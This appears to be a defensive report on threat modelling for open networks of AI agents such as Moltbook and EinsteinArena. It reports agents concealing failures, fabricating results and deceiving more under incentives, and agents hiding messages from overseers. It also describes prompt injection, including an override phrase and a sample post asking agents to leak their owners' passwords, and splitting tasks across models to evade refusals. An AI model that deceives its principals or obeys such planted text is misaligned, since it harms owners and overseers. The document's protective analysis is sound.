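# Threat modelling for open multi-agent collaboration: planning for deceptive and malicious participants

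## Open collaboration networks and why their participants need a threat model

An open collaboration network is a shared workspace, forum or repository that accepts work from AI agents and people whom its operator does not control. The operator is whoever runs the network and sets its rules. An outside participant is any agent or person in the network whom the operator neither runs nor controls. A contribution is anything a participant submits, such as a message, a proof, a piece of code or a vote. Engineers have long protected ordinary software by writing a threat model, which describes what needs protecting and from whom. Open networks of AI agents are much newer. The three described below all opened between January and March 2026, and they violate some of the assumptions behind threat modelling for ordinary software.

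*Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026) describes agents as "goal-driven computer programs that can act autonomously". Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model reads text, such as a task or a web page, and writes a next step. Ordinary software then carries out that step, perhaps by opening a file or sending an email, and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

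An agent works on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source personal assistant released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) describes how people create such an agent and then direct it to join a forum for other people's agents. The agent takes part without its principal, but it can still use the principal's files and messaging apps.

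Agents with different owners can also deal with each other directly through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025. Each agent publishes an agent card, which lists its skills and the address where it accepts requests. An agent that needs help can look through these cards and pass on a task without a person arranging the exchange. Huawei, for example, uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside other companies' apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026. Agents can split up a job this way without sharing their internal memory, which protects each owner's secrets but also prevents either side from inspecting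 the other's agent.

### One operator's team and a network anyone can join

When a single company runs a team of agents, it chooses the model behind each one, writes their instructions, decides which tools they may use and keeps the logs. The agents can still make mistakes, but the company can inspect any of them and shut them all down.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, describe the problems that arise when agents belong to different organisations. The agents no longer share a common goal, so a financial firm's agent and a healthcare firm's agent may each withhold or distort information to suit their owners. No shared authority vouches for identities, and each organisation keeps its own logs, which makes it very hard to trace a bad decision back to the message that caused it. Membership also changes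 during a task, and unvetted agents can join partway through. Ko and colleagues argue that traditional threat modelling fails under these conditions because it assumes a stable set of components.

In a network open to the public, the operator may not even know who the other owners are. Outsiders can see little about the agents on Moltbook, the forum that OpenClaw users send their agents to. These agents run on various language models, and their owners give them differing standing instructions about personality and interests, as *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) records. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, studied the same forum mostly through its public posts and report that they generally did not know which models, prompts, memory systems and tools were behind individual accounts. An operator therefore has no basis for inferring good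 behaviour from common training or a common policy.

Vetting each agent individually would not solve the problem. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through messages or by changing a shared environment. Its central claim is that security in such systems is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

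In a 2024 experiment, Jones and colleagues used two language models to produce vulnerable code. Claude 3 Opus was capable of writing it but refused harmful requests, while a Llama 2 model with its safeguards broken would comply but was much weaker. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the experimenters split the job, sending the difficult but innocent-looking parts to the stronger model and the objectionable parts to the weaker one, success rose to 43%. An inspector who examined each request to the stronger model would have found little to object to. Both models are now old, so the percentages probably tell us little about current ones, but the method doesn't depend on these particular models.

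Reading all the traffic may not be enough either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work in which language models hid messages to each other in small choices of wording while an equally capable overseer monitored them. They acknowledge that much of their catalogue covers threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that few people have yet seen in practice. An operator should therefore treat it as a list of threats to plan for, rather than as evidence of how often they occur.

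### Three live networks

EinsteinArena is a site where agents work on open problems in mathematics. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues launched it on 19 March 2026, and *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes it. Each problem has a leaderboard, a discussion board and a public program that scores submissions. The people behind the agents don't have to identify themselves. By May, agents there had beaten the best known results on 11 problems. One problem was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in eleven dimensions, and the agents raised the record from 593 to 604.

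ClawInstitute, from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, applies the idea to science more broadly. Zitnik Lab (2026) describes it as "shared research boards for long-running collaborative discovery". Agents propose ideas, criticise one another's reasoning and run computer experiments with a library of more than 1,000 scientific tools. In an early trial, they suggested mutations to improve a protein, saw existing laboratory results, and revised their suggestions over several rounds. It is less clear how open the site is in practice. The researchers themselves launched the agents that John describes, while a forum comment titled *ClawInstitute* calls the site "a public exchange for AI scientists and agent swarms". It may fall somewhere between a closed team and an open network.

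Moltbook has no shared task. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum for agents on any subject, and Meta announced in March that it was buying the site. Di Ciocco and colleagues counted 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from 183,565 accounts up to 31 July, or roughly 113,000 contributions a day, far more than a human staff could read. Some of the content was harmful, and observers doubted from the first week that all of it was authentic.

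### Four terms

A full threat model sets out what must be protected, from whom, what those parties can do, and which defence counters each threat. For example, a mathematics network might include this entry: the leaderboard must show only valid results, anyone with an account could submit a false one, so a program tests every submission before the ranking changes. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that the model should define what is out of scope, and that claims about whether a safeguard is adequate depend on it. Without a threat model, calling a network "secure" has no definite meaning because the threats are unspecified.

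A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from someone less trusted to something more trusted. If the operator has an agent that summarises new posts each morning and also holds the password to the network's database, there is a boundary where the agent reads a stranger's post. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe that people move these boundaries whenever they delegate. Handing a task to an agent adds to what its principal has to trust and gives an attacker another place to get in.

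Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as material but that someone wrote to make the agent follow their instructions. In direct injection, a person types the instructions to the agent, such as "ignore your earlier rules and do this instead." In indirect injection, the instructions are in something the agent reads while working, such as a comment on a dataset that ends with a request to email the reader's private files to a given address. Indirect injection matters more in an open network because others wrote nearly everything an agent reads there.

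In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. For example, someone could register two hundred agents, have one post a worthless result, and use the other 199 to vote it to the top of the page.

### Why a post can act on its readers

A malicious post on an ordinary forum has to persuade somebody. An agent can act on one more directly, because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. Developers can label which passages come from the principal and which from a stranger, and can train a model to respect the labels. But the model still has to respect them every time, even when an attacker has had time to refine the wording.

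Suppose someone posts a helpful note about spreadsheets on Moltbook, and its last line asks any agent reading it to search its owner's messages for passwords and put them in a reply. A person would find the line odd and ignore it, but an agent's model might treat it as a request to fulfil. The agent may already have the means to do so, since OpenClaw agents can reach their owners' files and messaging apps. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that Moltbook has a "heartbeat", a timer that sends agents to the site about every four hours to browse, post and comment, so an agent may read the note and act on it while its owner is asleep.

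The reply can pass the same line on. Ko and colleagues cite experiments in which a single poisoned input copied itself from agent to agent through rounds of conversation until all of them produced what the attacker wanted. These experiments establish that an honest agent with a well-meaning owner and a clean record can deliver an attack after reading a malicious post. They don't establish whether an injection would spread as well across a live forum of mixed models.

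Forbidding agents to act on anything they read would stop this, but it would also stop the collaboration. EinsteinArena publishes its instructions for registering and submitting solutions in a text file, so an agent that refused to follow instructions from a web page could not take part. The discussion boards raise a milder form of the same difficulty. A post that recommends a different optimisation method both gives information about the problem and suggests an action, which a good collaborator will often take. The agent has to separate suggestions that serve its task from ones that serve somebody else's, using only the text and whatever it knows about the source.

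### The default rule, and what it leaves open

*Agent2Agent (A2A) Samples*, the A2A project's official sample code, includes a notice telling developers of real applications to treat every agent they do not directly control as "a potentially untrusted entity". The notice covers everything such an agent sends, including messages, finished work and task status reports. Its example is an agent card with crafted text in the description field. An application that pastes this description into a prompt is exposed to prompt injection. Agents read cards when deciding whom to work with, so the attack can happen before the two agents have exchanged any work.

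The rule is a reasonable starting point because it bases suspicion on control, which an operator can establish, rather than on reputation or good manners, which a stranger can fake. But it gives the same label, "potentially untrusted", to a large company's agent and to an account opened a minute ago.

Cryptography helps less here than one might hope. Since version 1.0, A2A has specified how to sign an agent card and check the signature, so that a reader can detect tampering. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that this establishes only the card's integrity, and that whether to give work to the organisation behind the key is a separate decision. An A2A agent that reaches a step beyond its authority can also pause and ask for approval, but the standard does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*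 (2026) lists this among the things that A2A deliberately leaves to implementers. That seems a reasonable choice for a standard that direct competitors share, but it means each operator has to define these terms.

The rule also doesn't specify in what way an agent is untrusted. An agent might post a correct proof under a false name, or it might use its owner's real name and post, with the best intentions, a script that deletes the reader's files. An identity check would flag the agent that posted the correct proof and miss the one that posted the harmful script.

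Ko and colleagues note that defences against the spread of malicious commands often make agents worse at their tasks, and that banning all private coordination between agents would ban cooperation as well as conspiracy. They still recommend that the field pause large-scale deployment across organisations until it has answers to all seven of their challenges, but companies are already running A2A in production.

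On EinsteinArena, a strict reading of the rule, with "potentially untrusted" taken to mean "keep out", would have excluded both of the agents that first improved the sphere record, because the site never required their owners to say who they were. One of them, alpha_omega_agents, had left a promising but invalid arrangement on the site. The other, KawaiiCorgi, found a better way to optimise it, then rounded the nearly whole numbers in the result to exact ones, which gave a valid arrangement of 594 spheres. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend that to 604.

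## Five kinds of participant and how to tell them apart

An operator would want to remove a saboteur but send a bug report to a well-meaning agent whose code is faulty. To start telling them apart, the operator can ask whether the participant's work is useful to the task, whether the participant is acting in good faith, and whether it is hiding anything others rely on.

A helpful participant offers useful work in good faith. An irrelevant participant does no direct harm but contributes nothing relevant to the task, like an agent that posts greetings in a thread about sphere packing. A careless participant means well but submits wrong or unsafe work. A deceptive participant knowingly misrepresents its work, identity or aims, usually for its own gain. A malicious participant aims to damage the network or use it to harm others, openly or in secret.

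Work can be useful without being correct. The arrangement that alpha_omega_agents left on EinsteinArena was invalid, but it still led to a new record. Hiding here means misleading others about something that matters to them, so a participant who gives no name on a site where users aren't asked for one is not hiding anything.

Good faith is the hardest of the three to judge, because nobody can observe an agent's intentions and it is unclear how far current agents have any. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids this problem by comparing what an agent reports with what it has seen. If a tool's output shows that a file does not exist, and the agent then reports a successful download, *DecepEval* counts the report as deceptive. An agent that passes on a tool's false report of success has, by this test, made an honest mistake.

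An agent can fail this test even if its principal is honest. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated agents built on 11 language models and found that they typically concealed failures from the people they worked for. The agents guessed results, substituted other sources for ones they could not reach, or fabricated files. A deceptive contribution is therefore weak evidence that the agent's principal is dishonest.

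| Kind | What it does | Useful? / Good faith? / Hides something? | What an observer sees | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Offers work that moves the task forward | Yes / yes / no | Work that passes tests or that others build on | Light checks and quick acceptance |
| Irrelevant | Posts material that does not bear on the task | No / usually / no | Harmless posts that nobody uses | Filters and limits on volume |
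| Careless | Submits wrong or unsafe work without noticing | Partly or not at all / yes / no | Plausible work that fails a test | Tests of the work itself, with an explanation to the sender |
| Deceptive | Misstates its work, identity or aims | Sometimes / no / yes | Plausible work, with claims that nobody can reproduce or that its own logs contradict | Independent tests of its claims, and a record of earlier ones |
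| Malicious | Tries to damage the network or to harm others through it | Sometimes, as cover / no / usually | Anything from open vandalism to months of good work before one attack | Tight limits on what a contribution can touch, and removal |

These categories are provisional, and they overlap. A malicious participant is often deceptive too, since an attack works better when nobody expects it, but a vandal who posts abuse under its own name deceives nobody. A deceptive participant may have no malicious aim, such as one who does good work under a false name.

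Harm can also look like ordinary participation. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to schedule a meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants. The researchers replaced one honest agent with one that replied promptly but kept making excuses for why its principal could not attend. With one model, the professor's agent often booked the meeting with everybody else and then cancelled it. With another, it often left the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor to decide. Any single message from the stalling agent would probably have seemed helpful. If a participant fits two descriptions, an operator can record both and choose the defence for the more dangerous one.

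Wikipedia's volunteers came to make a similar distinction through experience. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a machine-learning service that scored Wikipedia edits as they came in. The volunteers who patrolled new edits wanted to respond very differently to vandalism and to well-meant mistakes, even though both made articles worse. The ORES team therefore asked volunteers to judge separately whether an edit was damaging and whether it was made in good faith, and trained a model for each judgment. Patrollers could then find the well-meant mistakes, which are common among new editors, and respond to them constructively.

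### Crashes, Byzantine faults and selfish machines

Computer scientists classified unreliable participants long before AI agents existed. The simplest failure in a distributed system is a crash fault, in which a machine stops and sends nothing more. A machine with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including crashing, altering data or sending different answers to different neighbours. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors.

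The Byzantine category deliberately groups broken, misconfigured, hacked and hostile machines together, regardless of motive. If a protocol can reach agreement whatever these machines do, its designer doesn't need to know why they do it, but does have to assume a limit on how many there are. Careless, deceptive and malicious participants all count as Byzantine when they send wrong answers.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) divides the category again for language-model agents. Faulty agents follow the rules but give wrong answers, while adversarial agents break the rules, and an agent dealing with one cannot tell which kind it is. The paper describes a faulty agent as only temporarily Byzantine, since it may correct itself after seeing better answers. The distinction matters to an operator because feedback can turn a careless participant into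 a helpful one, but may only teach an attacker what to hide next time.

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, found the split between correct and faulty machines too coarse for a different reason. They were building a backup service for groups such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory, whose members would store copies of one another's files. Every member had a motive to cheat a little, for example by using other people's disk space while offering less of their own. If they had counted this cheating as a fault, they could not have assumed that only a minority of machines were faulty.

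The BAR model has three classes of participant. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when departing from it would benefit them. Rational participants depart from it if and only if this increases their net benefit, counting both what they give up, such as storage and bandwidth, and what they gain, such as a safe backup. Byzantine participants may depart from it for any reason, including malfunction or a wish to do harm. The service has to keep its guarantees when at most (n − 2)/3 of the n participants are Byzantine and all the others are rational. A group of 30 could include up to nine Byzantine participants.

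Some cheating in this system leaves proof. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages together prove that it broke its promise. Silence is harder to judge, because when one member complains that another never answered, an outsider cannot tell whether the accused kept quiet or the accuser is lying. Aiyer and colleagues handle such cases with incentives. Members stop serving anyone who withholds an expected message, and they can give a slow member extra work, called "penance".

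An open network can adopt these classes more easily than the guarantees. The backup service relies on a trusted authority that decides who may join and gives each member one identity, and it is not intended for systems with open membership. Its designers also assume they know what rational participants want, and they class anyone who pursues an unknown goal as Byzantine. The operator of an open network seldom knows what the agents' owners want, so on a strict reading many ordinary self-interested agents would be classed as Byzantine, along with attackers.

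### A game between legitimate and malicious users

In *Game Theoretic Modeling of Malicious Users in Collaborative Networks*, Theodorakopoulos and Baras (2008) ask how much damage malicious users can do when nobody else knows who they are. The players are users of a network, each linked to some neighbours. In every round, each user either cooperates with all its neighbours, for instance by forwarding their data, or defects. Legitimate users know only their own type and what their neighbours have done, while malicious users know everyone's type and can coordinate perfectly.

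Cooperating takes a legitimate user effort E on each link. If the neighbour cooperates too, the link works and the user receives a benefit N, which is larger than E. A malicious user gains exactly what the legitimate user loses.

| Legitimate user | Malicious neighbour | Legitimate user's payoff | Malicious neighbour's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | N − E | E − N |
| Cooperates | Defects | −E | E |
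| Defects | Either | 0 | 0 |

Each legitimate user tracks how often each neighbour has cooperated, treats that frequency as the chance that the neighbour will cooperate in the next round, and cooperates if the average across its neighbours is at least E/N. A user who gains little from the network relative to its effort therefore requires a higher rate of cooperation from its neighbours.

A legitimate user whose only neighbour is malicious demands cooperation with frequency θ, which here is E/N. The neighbour does best by defecting whenever its record is at θ or above and cooperating whenever it is below. Its record then settles at θ. It gains E in each round it defects, which is a share 1 − θ of rounds, so it averages (1 − θ)E per round. Theodorakopoulos and Baras prove that no strategy can earn more. With E = 1 and N = 2, the legitimate user demands cooperation half the time and loses 0.5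 per round. With N = 1.25, it demands cooperation 80% of the time and loses 0.2 per round.

So demanding users limit the damage without learning who is malicious, but they don't escape it. The malicious neighbour cooperates only in the rounds when its victim has given up and is defecting, so a neighbour with an 80% record of cooperation has been of no use. Having other neighbours who cooperate makes things worse. If a user has k neighbours and all but the malicious one always cooperate, the user demands only θ = k(E/N) − (k − 1) from the malicious one, or zero if that number is negative. With E/N at 0.8 and five neighbours, θ is zero, and the malicious user can defect forever because the other four always cooperate.

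In a second version of the game, legitimate users want to find the malicious neighbour and cut the link to it. Cooperation from a legitimate neighbour is now worth +1 and cooperation from a malicious one −1, but a user sees only its total payoff. Suppose a user has six neighbours, one of them malicious. The user and four neighbours cooperate, and the user's payoff is 2 instead of the 4 it would get if all four were legitimate. The malicious neighbour must therefore be one of those four. In the next round, three neighbours cooperate, including two of those four, and the payoff is 1 instead of 3, which leaves those two as suspects. The method works if legitimate users cooperate at random, since a malicious user could copy a predictable pattern and stay hidden.

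Legitimate users give up useful cooperation while the search lasts. With five legitimate neighbours and one malicious one, searching is worthwhile only for users who value the next round at more than about 90% of the current one. Less patient users do better to tolerate the malicious neighbour and accept a payoff of 4 per round than to search for the full 5.

The games fit slow sabotage and freeloading better than prompt injection. Malicious users in the first game can only withhold help, and the analysis of the second leaves out cases where a single act of cooperation could destroy the network. A prompt injection that steals a password with one post comes close to such a case. The games also have no careless users, so a bad record never comes from an honest mistake.

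### The participant who helps only while it pays

The five kinds leave out the participant that BAR calls rational, and the legitimate users in the game are selfish too. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the choice such a participant faces in markets where AI agents trade. A good reputation brings future business, so the agent has a reason to keep it. At some point, though, the agent may gain more by cheating a customer who trusts it, particularly if its controller can abandon the identity and easily create another.

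It seems better to keep the five kinds as descriptions of present conduct, and to note separately what might make a participant change, than to add a sixth kind for self-interested participants. An observer could not recognise the sixth kind, because a self-interested participant looks helpful while helping benefits it and deceptive once it starts to cheat. There is still a fair case for adding it. Incentives work on self-interested participants, whereas a careless one does not know that it is doing anything wrong and a malicious one may accept a loss to do damage.

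For AI agents, that note should cover more than the owner's profit. Xu and colleagues wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one that added pressure, an incentive, a chance to escape checks, or conflicting goals. All nine models deceived more often in the altered version. On tasks that required using tools and reporting the results, GPT 5.6-Sol's rate of deception rose from 2.2% to 36.8%. The models' ranking could also change. On the same kind of task, GPT 5.6-Terra deceived less often than Claude Opus 5 in the neutral version (4.5% against 9.3%) but more often in the altered one (45.5% against 36.0%).

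The researchers designed the second versions to tempt the models, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents deceive on a live network. They do suggest that an operator partly determines which kind of participant it gets, since a leaderboard gives agents an incentive to deceive and unchecked reports give them an opportunity.

### One false result, three explanations

Suppose agents on a mathematics network are trying to beat a packing record. One of them posts that it ran a new optimisation method from 10,000 random starting points and never got past the current record. The claim is false and the method works, but the other agents abandon it. The network's scoring program cannot catch the false claim, because it only tests arrangements and nobody has submitted one.

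A careless agent could have written the post. Perhaps its script cut off every run after one second instead of one minute, and the agent accurately reported what the log showed. A deceptive agent could have written the same words after its runs crashed at number 40, or because its owner wanted to keep rivals away from a promising method. The author could also be a hijacked honest participant, which someone else is using for their own purposes without its owner's knowledge. It may have read another post on the board that ended with an instruction for any agent reading it to report the method as a failure.

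The operator should ask for the run log first. The careless agent's log shows 10,000 very short runs, which matches its post. In the other cases the log and the post don't match, and the operator needs to see what the agent read before it wrote the post. An instruction to misreport suggests that the owner is responsible if it is in the owner's prompt, and that the agent was hijacked if it is in a stranger's post. If there is no such instruction, the agent may have covered up a failure, like the agents that Guo and colleagues tested. The owner can check for a hijacking by running the agent several times each with and without the suspicious post. If the false report appears only when that post is present, the post is very likely the cause.

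The owner holds most of this evidence, and a deceptive owner can withhold it or make it up. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for agents that pass a task along a chain. Each agent signs what it sends and includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous message, so nobody can later alter, remove or reorder a step without leaving a trace. A language model acting as auditor then reads the whole chain and names the agent at fault.

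One of the attacks tested resembles the hijacking above. The attacker asked an honest agent to return a false answer on its behalf, so that the honest agent would get the blame. When the agents ran on GPT-6.1-Sol, this spoiled the answer in 86% of the otherwise successful runs that reached the attacker. The auditor still identified the attacker 99% of the time. Across 13 kinds of attack, it caught the attacker in 98% of cases, although for four of those kinds it could only narrow the blame to two agents.

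These figures are impressive, but they measure performance on a narrower question than the operator's. The auditor is told that an attack has taken place and asked who did it, so it would presumably accuse somebody even if the chain had gone wrong through an honest mistake. A signature would not settle the packing example either, because the disputed log comes from inside a single agent. Signing the log would prove that the agent had vouched for it, but not that the runs took place.

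Without logs, agents judge one another poorly. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude that when nobody vouches for strangers, agents can no longer tell a failure to coordinate from hostile behaviour. They cite a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which a hidden enemy tries to pass as a friend. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of the games, whereas among competent human players each side wins about half.

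### Labelling the sender or the contribution

Security researchers often give a hijacked agent the same name as its attacker. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) uses "malicious agents" for both agents that an attacker has planted and benign ones that an attacker has taken over, as do Laws and colleagues. In *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), by contrast, the adversary is a single legitimate participant with ordinary privileges. The paper treats the other agents as honest but does not assume that they will interpret what they receive safely.

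A single name is good enough while an attack is under way, because a hijacked agent can do as much harm as a hostile one, but it is a bad guide to what should happen next. Banning the hijacked agent removes a helpful participant from the network and leaves the poisoned post in place for the next reader. By the three questions, the agent acted in good faith and hid nothing, but its contribution was malicious. The operator should therefore remove the contribution, trace the post behind it and warn the owner. It may also have to suspend the agent until the owner has checked its memory for leftover instructions. An agent that obeys strangers is often careless, but carelessness still calls for repair more than for a permanent ban.

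Labels on senders also go out of date. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same persona, memories and rules, then put each under pressure to break a policy in 12 regulated fields. Over 5,760 runs, some model changes significantly altered the agent's compliance and others had no measurable effect. Every model promised full compliance beforehand, so asking the agent would not have revealed the change. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can outlive its model, software, machine and provider, and asks whether an agent given a new model has moved to it or died. An operator who has labelled an account "helpful" faces the same question, usually without knowing that anything has changed.

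A participant's label can also affect how their work is judged. In an example from Halfaker and Geiger, ORES gave an edit a 93.9% chance of being harmless if a registered user had made it, and 91.2% if an anonymous user had, with nothing else changed. The team hid editors' identities from the volunteers who labelled edits to train such models, to reduce this kind of bias.

Judging the content of a message can also work better than relying on what the sender says about itself. Lee and colleagues put four honest agents running GPT-5.6-Sol together with three adversarial ones that claimed complete confidence in wrong answers. The honest agents had solved every problem on their own. Their accuracy fell to 10% under a method that relied on stated confidence, but was 93% when each agent scored the answers itself.

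The reason to label participants anyway is that some misconduct is visible only across an account's history. One false report about an optimisation method could be a bug. Suppose the same account has made ten false reports, and every one steered rivals away from something its owner was working on. An operator that judged each post separately, without recording who sent it, would see ten unrelated bugs. But if honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to help or hurt the owner, all ten would help only about once in a thousand times. A single faulty script could also produce all ten, so the pattern is a reason to ask for logs but doesn't prove deception.

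A history can also settle disputes that can't be resolved from a single case. When two agents blame each other for a corrupted message, the auditor designed by Laws and colleagues has to suspect both. Laws and colleagues expect that over time a malicious agent would keep turning up in disputes with different partners, while its honest partners built up clean exchanges elsewhere. In the backup service of Aiyer and colleagues, selfish members behave well because they can later lose service for misconduct, which requires a record of who did what.

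The most defensible arrangement is probably to label each contribution first and treat a participant's label as a dated summary of its contributions. A participant with a good summary can get faster handling but not an exemption from checks, since a patient attacker can build up a good summary on purpose. After a declared change of model or owner, the operator should retest the agent's conduct, as Kang and colleagues recommend after any change of model, but keep the old record on file. Otherwise, a deceptive participant could clear its record by announcing a new model every time it was caught.

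## Writing the threat model: what to protect, where it can be reached and by whom

The damage that each kind of participant can do depends on the design of the network. In an invented network, called the example network here, outside agents and people work on optimisation problems, post results, discuss methods, share code and review one another's work. In a typical week the network receives 1,000 outside contributions, of which 600 are useful, 250 irrelevant, 130 careless and 15 deliberately false, while 5 carry an attack. These figures are also invented and aren't estimates for any real network.

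The operator has three staff: an engineer, a moderator and a research lead. It runs a program that scores results and a shared memory of accepted findings, which agents read before they start work. It also runs a summarising agent, which reads new posts each morning and saves a digest in the network's database.

The operator can write a threat model in seven steps:

1. List what the network has to protect.
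2. Draw every path by which outside contributions enter, and follow each one to its end.
3. Mark the trust boundaries on those paths.
4. At each boundary, ask what every kind of participant could do.
5. Rate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do.
6. Give each threat a defence and a person responsible for it.
7. Record what the model assumes and what the network leaves undefended.

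### Assets, paths and boundaries

The example network has to protect the correctness of its results, its shared memory, its credentials (the passwords and keys its software uses), its reviewers' time, its participants' private data and its reputation. Reviewers' time is easy to overlook because an attacker who wastes it takes nothing. But reading 1,000 contributions at five minutes each would take 83 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work for one person.

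Shared memory needs protection even when nobody is attacking it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace. In 2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a second agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

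The next step is to draw the paths. A post on the example network goes to the discussion board, then to the summarising agent, then into the database as part of a digest, and finally to every agent that reads the digest. Code, results, reviews, votes and profile descriptions each have their own paths. The drawing can go out of date while the system is running, because an agent that can install tools or follow links can open new paths. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to connect an OpenClaw agent to a new chat channel. The agent then took messages from the attacker's bot over Telegram.

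A path may cross several trust boundaries, and a check at the last one can miss where the data came from. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a code-scanning tool that flagged a suspicious database query but missed its origin. The values in the query came from a language model, which had taken them from a user's input that had crossed three trust boundaries unchecked. The example network has a similar path. When the summarising agent writes to the database, the request comes from the operator's own trusted software, even if a stranger's post prompted it.

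### Asking what could happen at each boundary

Microsoft's STRIDE method gives engineers six classes of threat to look for, and the initials of those classes spell its name. The examples below apply it to the boundary where the summarising agent reads a post.

| Class | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | Signs a post as the moderator |
| Tampering | Changes data in transit or in storage | Edits a post after the moderator has read it |
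| Repudiation | Acts in a way that nobody can trace back | Posts through a shared account and denies it |
| Information disclosure | Steals data | Gets the agent to copy private records into the digest |
| Denial of service | Interrupts legitimate use | Submits so much text that the agent never finishes |
| Elevation of privilege | Does something without authorisation | Gets the agent to delete a rival's results |

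STRIDE is better at finding ways to break into a system than ways to misuse an ordinary account. *A Threatmodel for Trust-based Systems Consisting of Open, Heterogeneous and Distributed Agents* (Kantert, Klejnowski and colleagues, 2016) inadvertently shows this. It covers an open network whose members lend one another spare computing power, for example to render films, and separates threats that need only a member's normal abilities from those that need more, such as altering other members' messages. It assigns a STRIDE class to every threat in the second group, but to none of 15 of the 22 threats in the first, including false results, dishonest ratings and taking computing time without giving any back.

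Kantert and colleagues meant the STRIDE labels mainly for break-ins. A member who returns a false result has used its account in the normal way to send something untrue, without altering anybody's data, so "tampering" would have to be stretched to cover it. Kantert and colleagues use security software to handle break-ins and a system of mutual ratings to handle misuse.

They also exclude harm that nobody intended, such as the effects of faulty hardware. In the example network, the same exclusion would leave 130 of the 150 harmful contributions a week out of the threat model. The operator therefore has to ask about careless participants at every boundary, even though all six STRIDE classes describe an attacker.

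MAESTRO helps engineers search the system's parts. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced it after finding that STRIDE and five other established methods paid too little attention to attacks on machine-learning models and to agents that interact. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models, such as the language model behind an agent.
2. Data operations, which include stored documents and memory.
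3. Agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and to other agents.
4. Deployment and infrastructure, such as servers and networks.
5. Evaluation and observability, which covers scoring, logs and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet one another and their users.

The fifth layer is probably the most useful addition for the example network, because Huang lists the scoring program and the logs as targets, not just defences. Someone could bias the test cases towards their own agent, or feed false data to the monitoring system to hide an incident. The layers help less with identifying who might cause harm, since most of Huang's threats begin with a deliberate attacker.

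OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, combined the seven layers with its own catalogue of threats to AI agents, expanding the catalogue from 15 threats to 47. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the combination to real systems. According to OWASP's *Case Studies*, many of the most serious findings came from the added threats, such as a runaway agent or a hostile server that offers tools to agents.

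The case studies also support the rule that a preventive control should not depend on a language model following instructions. The example network's engineer could instruct the summarising agent never to reveal the database password, but a well-written injection might override that. If ordinary software saves the digest instead, the agent doesn't need the password and can't reveal it.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, propose 17 further classes of threat. They judge that the OWASP guide missed ten of them entirely and covered seven only in part. Several involve agents that nobody has hacked or impersonated. An agent might exaggerate its success so that a reviewing agent doesn't undo its work, or a reviewing agent might approve everything because both agents score better when tasks finish. Another class covers pressure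 on people, such as AI-generated messages that could help attackers manipulate or blackmail volunteers who maintain open-source software. The paper compares this with the long campaign against the compression tool xz Utils.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt deliberately consider what could happen, not only what has happened. Their classes are therefore good prompts for step four, but they give an operator little help in rating likelihood in step five.

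### Which defences survive in an open network

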